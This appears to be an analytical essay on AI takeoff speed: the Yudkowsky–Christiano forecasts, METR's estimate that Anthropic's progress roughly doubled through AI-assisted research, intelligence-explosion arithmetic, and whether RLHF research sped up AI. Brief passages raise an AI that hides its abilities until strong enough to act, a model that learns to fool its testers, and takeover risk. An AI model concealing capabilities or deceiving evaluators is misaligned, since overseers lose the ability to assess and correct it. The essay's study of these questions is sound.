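In one version of fast takeoff, a self-improving program, sometimes called a *seed AI*, gets far ahead of everything else in days or months, before anything comparable exists. This version is wrong if comparable systems come first, and they more or less have. Several companies now have AI that writes code for its own developers, and none of it came from a sudden leap. A defender could reply that these systems aren't comparable to the one they had in mind, but would then need to describe a system that would be.

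Christiano proposed a different version in 2018, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, in which case takeoff is slow. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. The two invented paths below both end in a year when output doubles.

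| Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years | Year 5 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 20% | 48% | 101% | 100% | Slow |
| 3% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 63% | 100% | Fast |

Even the slow path is quick by ordinary standards, since growth rises from 10% to 100% in three years. Christiano's forecast would be wrong if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years, and the fast view in this sense would be wrong if the four-year doubling came first. World output is not growing nearly fast enough for either doubling.

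In 2026, people mostly argue about the version of fast takeoff that begins when AI takes over AI research. Progress would then speed up enormously, perhaps fitting ten years of advances into six months. This is often called an *intelligence explosion*, and it could follow a long, gradual run-up. The prediction would be refuted if AI took over the research completely and progress became only modestly faster, but no company has yet automated its AI research completely.

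The same takeoff can be fast by one definition and slow by another. Suppose AI far beyond human ability arrives in November 2027. If world output doubles over the following year, takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, because output will have grown only about 12% in the previous four years. But if output takes four years to double because factories and power plants are slow to build, takeoff is slow by that test, even if the AI could have overthrown a government on its first day.

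Yudkowsky's forecast also covered a wider range than people usually remember. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started measuring. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the upper end of that range slow.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

Hanson thought AI would change the world over decades, as industrialisation did. Christiano later took over the gradual side of the argument. He reasoned that anyone who can build a very useful machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that it would have been useful too. Chess programs and ships improved in this way.

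Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers succeeded by building a machine that could fly, not one with four times the wingspan of earlier failures. He also pointed to human evolution, in which the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed fairly little, but the second led to language, science and nuclear weapons.

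Christiano admitted that the chimpanzee example was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, so it could have left easy improvements unused for a long time, whereas AI companies want useful AI and will take any easy improvement they can find. Yudkowsky accepted that this should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but he saw no reason to be confident that an AI with most of the ability and a fraction of the impact would come first.

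This part of the dispute depends on whether large, cheap improvements have gone unnoticed. The more money and talent companies put into the search, the less likely that seems, so Christiano's argument has probably become stronger since 2018. But the argument doesn't rule out an improvement that nobody knows how to look for.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky observed that computer chips took about a year and a half to double in density with humans doing the research. If researchers thought a million times faster, he saw no reason why the next doubling should still take that long. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He therefore predicted a period in which AI speeds up AI research by a modest factor, so finding one doesn't by itself support Yudkowsky's view.

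Finally, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why even smooth progress might look sudden in economic statistics. One is that regulators could keep useful AI off the market, and he said quite seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. The other is that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Both are plausible, but they make the view harder to test, because a quiet economy is then equally consistent with a coming explosion and with none.

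### Four claims about what comes first

The historical fast-takeoff view also included claims about the years before takeoff and about who would lead. These claims can be wrong even if the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is short.

One claim was that the decisive AI would come from a small, little-known project. It is unclear how firmly Yudkowsky or MIRI held this. Some people who read their early work closely came away expecting a seed AI with no forerunners, and they now think they would have forecast badly by deferring to it. Others recall it as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* left the speed of takeoff open and stressed the need to prepare for the fastest plausible case. Anyone who held the claim about a small project has been wrong so far. The most capable AI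 comes from some of the best-known and most expensive companies in the world, and a small project would now have to overtake them.

The claim that AI would have little economic effect before takeoff is false for revenue but could still prove right for economic growth. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early data for 2026. These companies earn much more than a project in a basement would, but their revenue is still only about a tenth of one per cent of world output. If takeoff came next year, economists would find hardly any trace of it in the earlier growth figures, much as Yudkowsky expected.

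Yudkowsky seems to have held quite firmly that AI would make a sudden jump in ability on the way to human level, like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The best recent candidate for such a jump is Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes as advancing by more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. That put Anthropic about six months ahead of trend, which is large for one model but tiny compared with seven million years of human evolution. According to the same analysis, the model may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to outside ones. So far the evidence counts against a sudden jump, since AI has passed through many levels of partial usefulness.

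The last claim is that one project would gain a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten explains that this matters for strategy because, in a fast takeoff, the leading project would control what happened next, and persuading governments would matter less. No company has such a lead now, but this doesn't settle the claim, which is about what happens during takeoff, when a lead of a few months could become enormous. One reason to doubt the claim is that, as Christiano and *AI 2027* both warn, China could steal the most important models or the methods for making them, which would leave at least two projects in front.

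### The reappraisal of "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons why building artificial general intelligence would by default kill everyone. Christiano replied about a week later and agreed with roughly half of it. A reviewer who reread both essays in 2026 still accepted most of Yudkowsky's list, but concluded that four years of progress had fit Christiano's views much better than Yudkowsky's.

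The reviewer's case rests on what Christiano and Yudkowsky each expected from AI in the meantime. Christiano predicted that developers would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, that it would speed up work in fields like software engineering well before it could run whole projects, and that the first big scientific gains would then come from people working closely with AI tools. These predictions describe 2026 fairly well. Yudkowsky warned of a sharp gain in ability that would defeat many safety methods at once. No such gain had occurred by the spring of 2026, although AI companies were already using AI heavily in their research. Until then, developers had only needed safety methods that would keep working from one model to the next.

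The reviewer also complained that Yudkowsky's arguments relied heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without specifying the level of ability at which the arguments would start to apply. Yudkowsky has often said that one can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. The reviewer replied that other people had predicted the path fairly well and disagreed with Yudkowsky about the landing.

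This is weaker evidence against fast takeoff than it first looks. *AGI Ruin* is mostly about how hard alignment is, and only a few of its points depend on speed. The two forecasters don't differ hugely either, since Christiano lost the Olympiad bet by underestimating AI. And steady progress can still lead to sudden danger. A model might become dangerous once it can reliably fool the people testing it. If that ability starts 50 units below the dangerous level and rises by one unit a month, nothing alarming happens for four years, and a forecaster who expected trouble looks steadily worse until the fiftieth month.

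Defenders of the fast view reply that the disputed phase hasn't started. They say the explosion begins when AI can do AI research with little human involvement, and that until recently people were still needed at nearly every stage. Tetlock's table of excuses is a reason to ask whether they named this condition beforehand. Yudkowsky did so in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which made recursive self-improvement the centre of the argument.

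The reply applies only to the claim about what happens after that point. It doesn't support the predictions of a small project or a jump to human level, which were about earlier years. It also means that backers of the fast view get no credit for the decade in which AI went from recognising pictures to writing software, because they made few predictions about it that others didn't also make.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

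If the disputed phase begins with AI doing AI research, one can look for early signs of it inside the companies. Some obvious measures are poor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its November assessment, METR tried to measure what the company was gaining from this activity.

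Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied Anthropic. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

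The central measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it doesn't account for whether METR chose the right way to analyse the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks,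 and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as high as 3.

It is also unclear whether the chart shows a faster pace or one big step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models METR included make this hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. The difference matters for takeoff because a step caused by one larger model will not repeat every few months, whereas a faster pace may continue.

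METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of early signs that AI might soon do so.

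Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed some of the evidence, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The full case may be stronger than the public one, since METR saw more of the evidence and was fairly convinced. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

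Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

METR's other work in November supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and concluded that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Next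 year's benchmarks may therefore not give a clear answer.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

A doubled pace sounds modest beside talk of superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it might not be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument works backwards from the overall pace to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

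1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, better methods have to account for the whole increase. When methods supply half of normal progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. When they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Better methods in turn need researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work has grown, that work must grow by the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much work.
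3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI helps them by a factor of about 12. If the trend compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Not long before, people who study the question had expected far less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered whether AI helped Anthropic as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour. The author thought this very unlikely, but wrote that if he believed it, his timelines would become radically shorter. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

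The second step has a weak point. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computing power for their experiments. METR excluded faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

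labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.4, not 1.7.

This affects how quickly AI progress could accelerate, as well as the size of the number. AI can copy itself and write code in minutes, but companies have to buy chips, and someone has to manufacture them. If the acceleration depends heavily on buying more chips, it is less likely to run away over a few months. It's fair to say that companies bought the chips because AI was useful, but that doesn't make the chips arrive any sooner.

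An explosion also requires improvements in AI to produce further improvements. Suppose that each improvement speeds up research and so leads to another *k* times as large, which leads to another *k* times as large again, and so on. The total is 1.25 times the first improvement if *k* is 0.2, and ten times if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit until something else constrains it.

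In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this simplified picture means a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam said that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate also came before METR's assessment, but METR did not measure the strength of the loop. A company can move twice as fast as before even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself.

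Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two issues more carefully than most. He made a large update towards AI taking over AI research soon, and only a moderate one towards an explosion afterwards. He divides the loop into three stages:

- Better AI does more research work. Davidson now thinks this stage much stronger than he had supposed.
- More research work leads to more total research effort, if a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't get in the way. A twofold speed-up counts against economists who thought such a shortage would stop any gain, but the shortage could still come later.
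- More research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this stage a little stronger than before, because some recent progress came more easily than expected.

He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "still could go either way". That seems right to me on the public evidence, and the redactions make it hard to say more.

Davidson adds that even without an explosion, full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could handle that.

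### What forecasters expect now

METR's assessment changed many people's forecasts within days. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that could overthrow a government, would arrive within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagreed about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster without more chips. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought some people were overreacting, though he shares most of their worries.

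| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Kokotajlo | A software-only singularity within three years | Above 50% |
| Erdil | A software-only singularity within three years | 10% to 20% |

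These five answers are to different questions. Christiano's figure is about how soon superintelligence will come, and someone could expect it later but still expect the final transition to be fast. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves plenty of time for an explosion after his three years have passed.

Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, even if automation adds no further speed. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a later date when the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Most of these methods rely on a few months of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is much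 weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

In 2026 someone who had recently spoken to Christiano reported that he now gave slow takeoff, by his own 2018 test, only a 40% chance. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, so it deserves little weight. If it is accurate, the leading defender of gradual takeoff now thinks a fast one more likely, having raised its probability from one in three to 60%.

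Project A beats project B if the probability of fast takeoff is at least 18%. Kokotajlo's estimate is far above that, and Erdil's range includes it. For a funder who had moved from 20% to 10% because of AI companies' revenue to return to 20%, November's evidence would have to be a little over twice as probable on the fast view as on the slow one. It isn't clear that it is, because Christiano's gradual picture also included a period of modest self-improvement. But it would be a mistake to call a bet on a short transition beyond human level wrong in December 2026, when well-informed sceptics still give it a chance of this size.

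### Right about the speed, wrong about the route

If takeoff is fast, it will probably begin in a large company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on chips. Some people who expected a fast takeoff expected it to begin somewhere else, and how much credit they should get depends on whether we score their prediction about its speed or about where it would begin.

Suppose a believer gave fast takeoff a 30% chance, made up of 25% for it beginning in a small project and 5% for it beginning in a large laboratory. A sceptic gave it 10%, made up of 1% for a small project and 9% for a large laboratory. Takeoff then turns out to be fast and begins in a large laboratory. The believer wins by a likelihood ratio of 3 if the forecasts are scored only on speed, but the sceptic wins by a ratio of 1.8 if they are also scored on where takeoff began, because the sceptic gave that combined outcome a 9%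 chance and the believer gave it 5%.

A reviewer judging whether the believer's *p* was reasonable can use the question about speed if the funded work would help by either route. Someone deciding whether to trust the believer's next forecast should use the detailed question, because it tests the believer's view of how AI develops. Few believers wrote down separate probabilities for the routes, so reviewers will usually have to work from the believers' stated reasons.

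Yudkowsky's argument about fast-thinking researchers doesn't depend on who employs them. If AI takes over research and progress keeps accelerating even when the supply of chips grows no faster than before, his main reason was sound, and he was mistaken about a detail, the small project. If progress is fast mainly because companies keep buying vastly more computing power, he was right about the speed for a reason he didn't give. If companies publish the records of computing power that Tadepalli and METR disagree over, those records could help tell these cases apart afterwards.

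If takeoff turned out to be fast, Christiano's leading forecast about it would have failed. That would be weak evidence against his judgment, because he had given that failure a one-in-three chance. He would still deserve credit for describing the years before takeoff well.

The route to a fast takeoff also affects how valuable a bet on it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord valued early work on fast takeoff because there would be no time to study the AI and no large influx of new researchers. In Astral Codex Ten's description of a fast takeoff, the conventional opinion when it begins is still that transformative AI is thirty years away. But researchers have now had years to study widely used AI, and prominent people are publicly discussing superintelligence within twelve months. A fast takeoff after this would still meet the definition, but without the conditions that made early work so valuable.

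Suppose the extra attention and research reduce project A's benefit in a fast takeoff from 1 point to 0.3, while project B's figures stay the same. The two projects are then equally good at *p* = 50%, where 0.3*p* = 0.1*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). A funder who still puts the probability of fast takeoff at 30% should now choose B. Work that began early enough to influence later research may have kept more of its value, but its backers would have to show that influence.

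## Working out what the research changed

The *counterfactual impact* of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Every ex post score needs this comparison, even though nobody can observe the second outcome. For example, to show that early work on fast takeoff influenced later research, its backers would have to say what later researchers would have done without it.

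Suppose takeoff is fast, project A succeeds and no catastrophe follows. If A cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, we would probably have survived without it, so our survival is only weak evidence that A helped. The chance of survival was 91% with A and 90% without it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. To find out whether A helped, a reviewer has to look at how AI developers used its results and ask whether they would otherwise have had something as good.

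### Dates and replacements

Research often changes only how soon an idea is discovered. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus. Without any one of them, the world would probably still have had the idea, perhaps some years later.

Suppose a grant produces a safety method at the start of 2027 that another team would have produced at the start of 2030. The value of those three years depends on when developers need the method. If they need it in 2028, they have it only because of the grant. If they need it in 2035, they would have had it anyway, and the grant's only benefit is whatever others built on the method in the meantime. If the need is equally likely to arise in any of the twenty years from 2027, the chance that it falls in the three-year gap is 15%.

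When the other team finds the problem solved, it will turn to something else, and whatever it achieves there is also partly due to the grant. The same reasoning applies to jobs, where people call it *replaceability*. If a laboratory's second choice would have done a job nine-tenths as well, the person it hires adds only a tenth of what they achieve in that job. A full account would also add what the second choice does elsewhere and subtract what the person hired would have done elsewhere.

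### Two teams and one result

When several people contribute to a result, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to its value. Suppose two teams work on a result worth 10. If either team would have produced it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, so the total is 0. If it took both teams, each has an impact of 10, so the total is 20.

| | Either team was enough | Both teams were needed |
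|---|---|---|
| Value with both teams | 10 | 10 |
| Value with only one team | 10 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact of each team | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the two impacts | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each team | 5 | 5 |

The impacts are correct, but they don't add up to the value of the result. Each compares the actual world with one where one team is missing and the other is still at work. To measure the teams' combined impact, we have to imagine both missing, which gives 10 in either case.

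The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides that 10 between them. Each team's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the teams could join. The first team to join adds all 10 if either team alone is enough, and the second adds all 10 if both are needed. Each team joins first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 5 in both cases.

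Teams can have different Shapley values. Suppose a result worth 10 requires team X and either Y or Z. X completes the required pair in four of the six orders in which the teams could join, and Y and Z each do so in one. X gets 6.7, and Y and Z get 1.7 each. Counterfactual impact would give X 10 and the others nothing. Shapley values always add up to the total, and a team that never adds anything gets nothing.

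Some people have proposed that donors and researchers use Shapley values to choose projects, so that two donors don't each claim full credit for something they did together. But this can lead to worse choices. Suppose one team is certain to produce a result worth 10 by itself. A second team, which could also produce it alone, can either join the first team, for a Shapley value of 5, or do a project worth 3 that nobody else would do. If it follows its Shapley value, it will join, and the world will get 10 instead of 13.

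Shapley values also seem to do better in some cases. Suppose a result worth 10 needs both teams, but each could instead do something worth 6 on its own. If each assumes the other will join, each counts a gain of 10 from joining against 6 from staying out. Both join, and the world gets 10 instead of 12. Had they used Shapley values, each would have compared 5 with 6 and stayed out. But their mistake was to decide separately, and a counterfactual that covered both teams would also have avoided it, by comparing 10 with 12.

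Shapley values also depend on whom we include. If the two teams both needed the same funder, there are three necessary contributors and each gets 3.3. With ten contributors, we would have to estimate the result for 1,024 possible groups, almost none of which ever existed. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit afterwards, but counterfactual impact is better for deciding what to do, as long as we consider people whose choices depend on one another as a group.

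### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Work that prevents a disaster also removes the best evidence that the work was needed. This is called the *preparedness paradox*. If researchers fix a dangerous flaw in AI and nothing goes wrong, people may conclude that the flaw was never dangerous. We would expect the same outcome whether the work stopped a real threat or there was never a threat. To tell which happened, we need cases where people faced the same threat but prepared less.

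The year 2000 computer problem arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

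Italy, Russia and South Korea had apparently done much less, but they also had few serious problems. Many small businesses and American schools had not finished their repairs by the new year either. If the repairs had prevented a general collapse, we would expect at least partial collapses in these places. The absence of such collapses is fairly good evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, or that people could have fixed many faults cheaply after they appeared.

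But a country that did little still benefited from what others did. Much of its software came from foreign companies that had already repaired it, and countries that started late could use tools and lessons that others had paid for. Some countries also relied less on computers. Suppose that 10% of important systems would have failed if nobody had made repairs, and that shared repairs cut this to 2% everywhere. A country that then spent heavily on its own systems might cut it to 1%. Comparing that country with one that did little would show a benefit of 1 percentage point, although shared and national repairs had together cut its failures by 9 points. As with the two teams, each country's own contribution can look small even if the joint one was large.

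Some faults did get through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So the problem was real, but the evidence from less prepared countries makes the worst predictions hard to believe. That evidence doesn't show how bad things would have been if nobody had done anything.

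Reviewers of AI safety research have even fewer comparisons to draw on. No country will stay out of a transition to superhuman AI, and safety methods spread between companies much as software repairs spread between countries. Reviewers can still compare developers that used a method with those that didn't, but such comparisons will probably understate the method's overall effect.

### The charge against alignment research

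Safety research may also have made things worse, which is a more serious problem than good work getting too little credit. The debate is mostly about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this training method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers who wanted to align AI did much of the early work at OpenAI from 2017. The method later helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to a surge of investment in AI.

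Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers did far more to advance AI's capabilities than they admit. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes much the same course of events at three companies:

- At OpenAI, work on RLHF led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. Several alignment researchers also joined WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly on the theory that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
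- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and pushed for large language models, which the company had largely neglected. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that became important for Google's Gemini models.
- Anthropic's first paper proposed to build a general assistant in order to study alignment on it. Ngo objects that this meant inventing the kind of system that would then need aligning.

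The researchers had defended RLHF as a first step towards ways of supervising AI whose work people can't check for themselves. According to Ngo, the next step largely didn't happen.

Ngo says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and found reasons to approve of each step. That criticizes their judgment, so it needs evidence about how they reasoned at the time. Showing that they sped AI up requires an estimate of what would have happened without their work.

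### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021, argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that someone had to try the simple method before anyone could study how it fails. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the deeper problems of doing so. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical ingredients.

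He also thinks the harm from speeding up AI was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. He guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of one per cent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

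Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought this far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. In the comments on Christiano's post, the two disagreed less about the money than about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2% to 5% of a year's investment in AI, broadly defined. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

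They disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would leave RLHF responsible for very little. He gave more credit to the convenient chat format and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become.

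These figures are for one method and one product. A commenter defending the alignment researchers on Ngo's post estimated that the whole safety community could have sped up AI by two to four years at most. These estimates measure different things, so the few days don't answer Ngo's broader charge, and the few years aren't grounds for condemning RLHF.

### Three different worlds without RLHF research

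A third position assumes yet another alternative history, in which other developers would have done the same thing with less care. One person replying to Ngo points out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many universities would have carried on. If everyone worried about catastrophe had stayed away, the people who worried least would have been the ones building AI.

| Position | What would have happened without the alignment researchers' work | Evidence that would support it |
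|---|---|---|
| Ngo's charge | Useful chatbots, and the investment they attracted, would have come noticeably later | By 2022, teams with no ties to alignment researchers had nothing similar under way |
| Christiano's defence | Developers would have built similar chatbots by imitation and added RLHF when it paid | Chatbots trained only by imitation were about as useful and popular |
| Others would have done it | Other developers would have built the same systems at about the same time, with fewer precautions | Independent developers had similar plans and took less care |

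The evidence on imitation is limited and hard to interpret. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He treats the larger model as one trained by imitation, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But OpenAI mentions only GPT-3, and if that was the original model, the result shows the value of further training in general. The small model had also been trained to please the same group of raters, and Ngo conceded in the comments that allowing for this could shrink its advantage considerably.

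Christiano pointed to two later versions of GPT-3, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and said the differences he had seen were modest. However, the two may also have differed in training data. His critics pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved wildly in early 2023 and had apparently not been through RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. A better test would be to train copies of one base model by each method, with equal effort, and let the public use them. Laboratories could still do this, but the public would no longer be seeing a good chatbot for the first time.

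Evidence on timing would have to come from records of what other developers were planning before November 2022. Habryka observed that Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory with its own RLHF system by then, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Sparrow, had also come from OpenAI, so Sparrow is not a clear counterexample. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done something equally good anyway. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning but was also sympathetic to safety, so his team is a poor proxy for developers who didn't care about safety.

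Suppose three teams of alignment researchers could each have produced a popular chatbot by 2023, and nobody else could have done so before 2025. Each team can truthfully say that its own work made almost no difference, because the other two would have done it. Together they still brought the chatbot forward by two years. Ngo makes this point about ChatGPT, since most of the others who were expected to build it also claimed to be working for alignment. If an unconnected team would have been ready in 2023 too, the whole group could truthfully say that it made almost no difference. Judging the group's effect therefore depends mainly on evidence about developers outside it, and very little of that evidence is public.

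Any estimate of how much later others would have done the work applies to its benefits as well as its harms. If others would have developed RLHF eighteen months later, the early work brought its commercial uses forward by eighteen months and its safety uses by about the same. A defender can't count the safety benefits as permanent while dismissing the harm as inevitable. One commenter on Ngo's post called this "a kind of accounting fraud". The benefits and harms don't necessarily cancel out, because eighteen months of one may matter much more than eighteen months of the other.

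### Whether sooner is worse

Christiano argues that some acceleration may even have helped. If companies hold back an easy improvement, they create an *overhang*, or unused potential that someone can later exploit all at once. He would prefer progress to start earlier and slow down as systems approach a dangerous level, because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems.

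Suppose that without ChatGPT, AI would have come close to the dangerous level in 2030 and reached it in 2031. With ChatGPT, it comes close in 2028 and reaches it in mid-2029. Researchers lose two years of early work but have eighteen months with nearly dangerous systems instead of twelve. The trade is worthwhile only if a year of late work is worth more than four years of early work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought late work might be several times more valuable, so the trade may or may not be worthwhile.

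Ngo reasonably objects that people have used the same argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. If they speed up everything, nothing will be left to hold it back. The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit, but many of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips. A commenter answered that even this self-improvement would be slower if it began when there were fewer chips. That is true, but anyone defending the argument this way would have to show that the slowdown is large enough to make up for the lost years.

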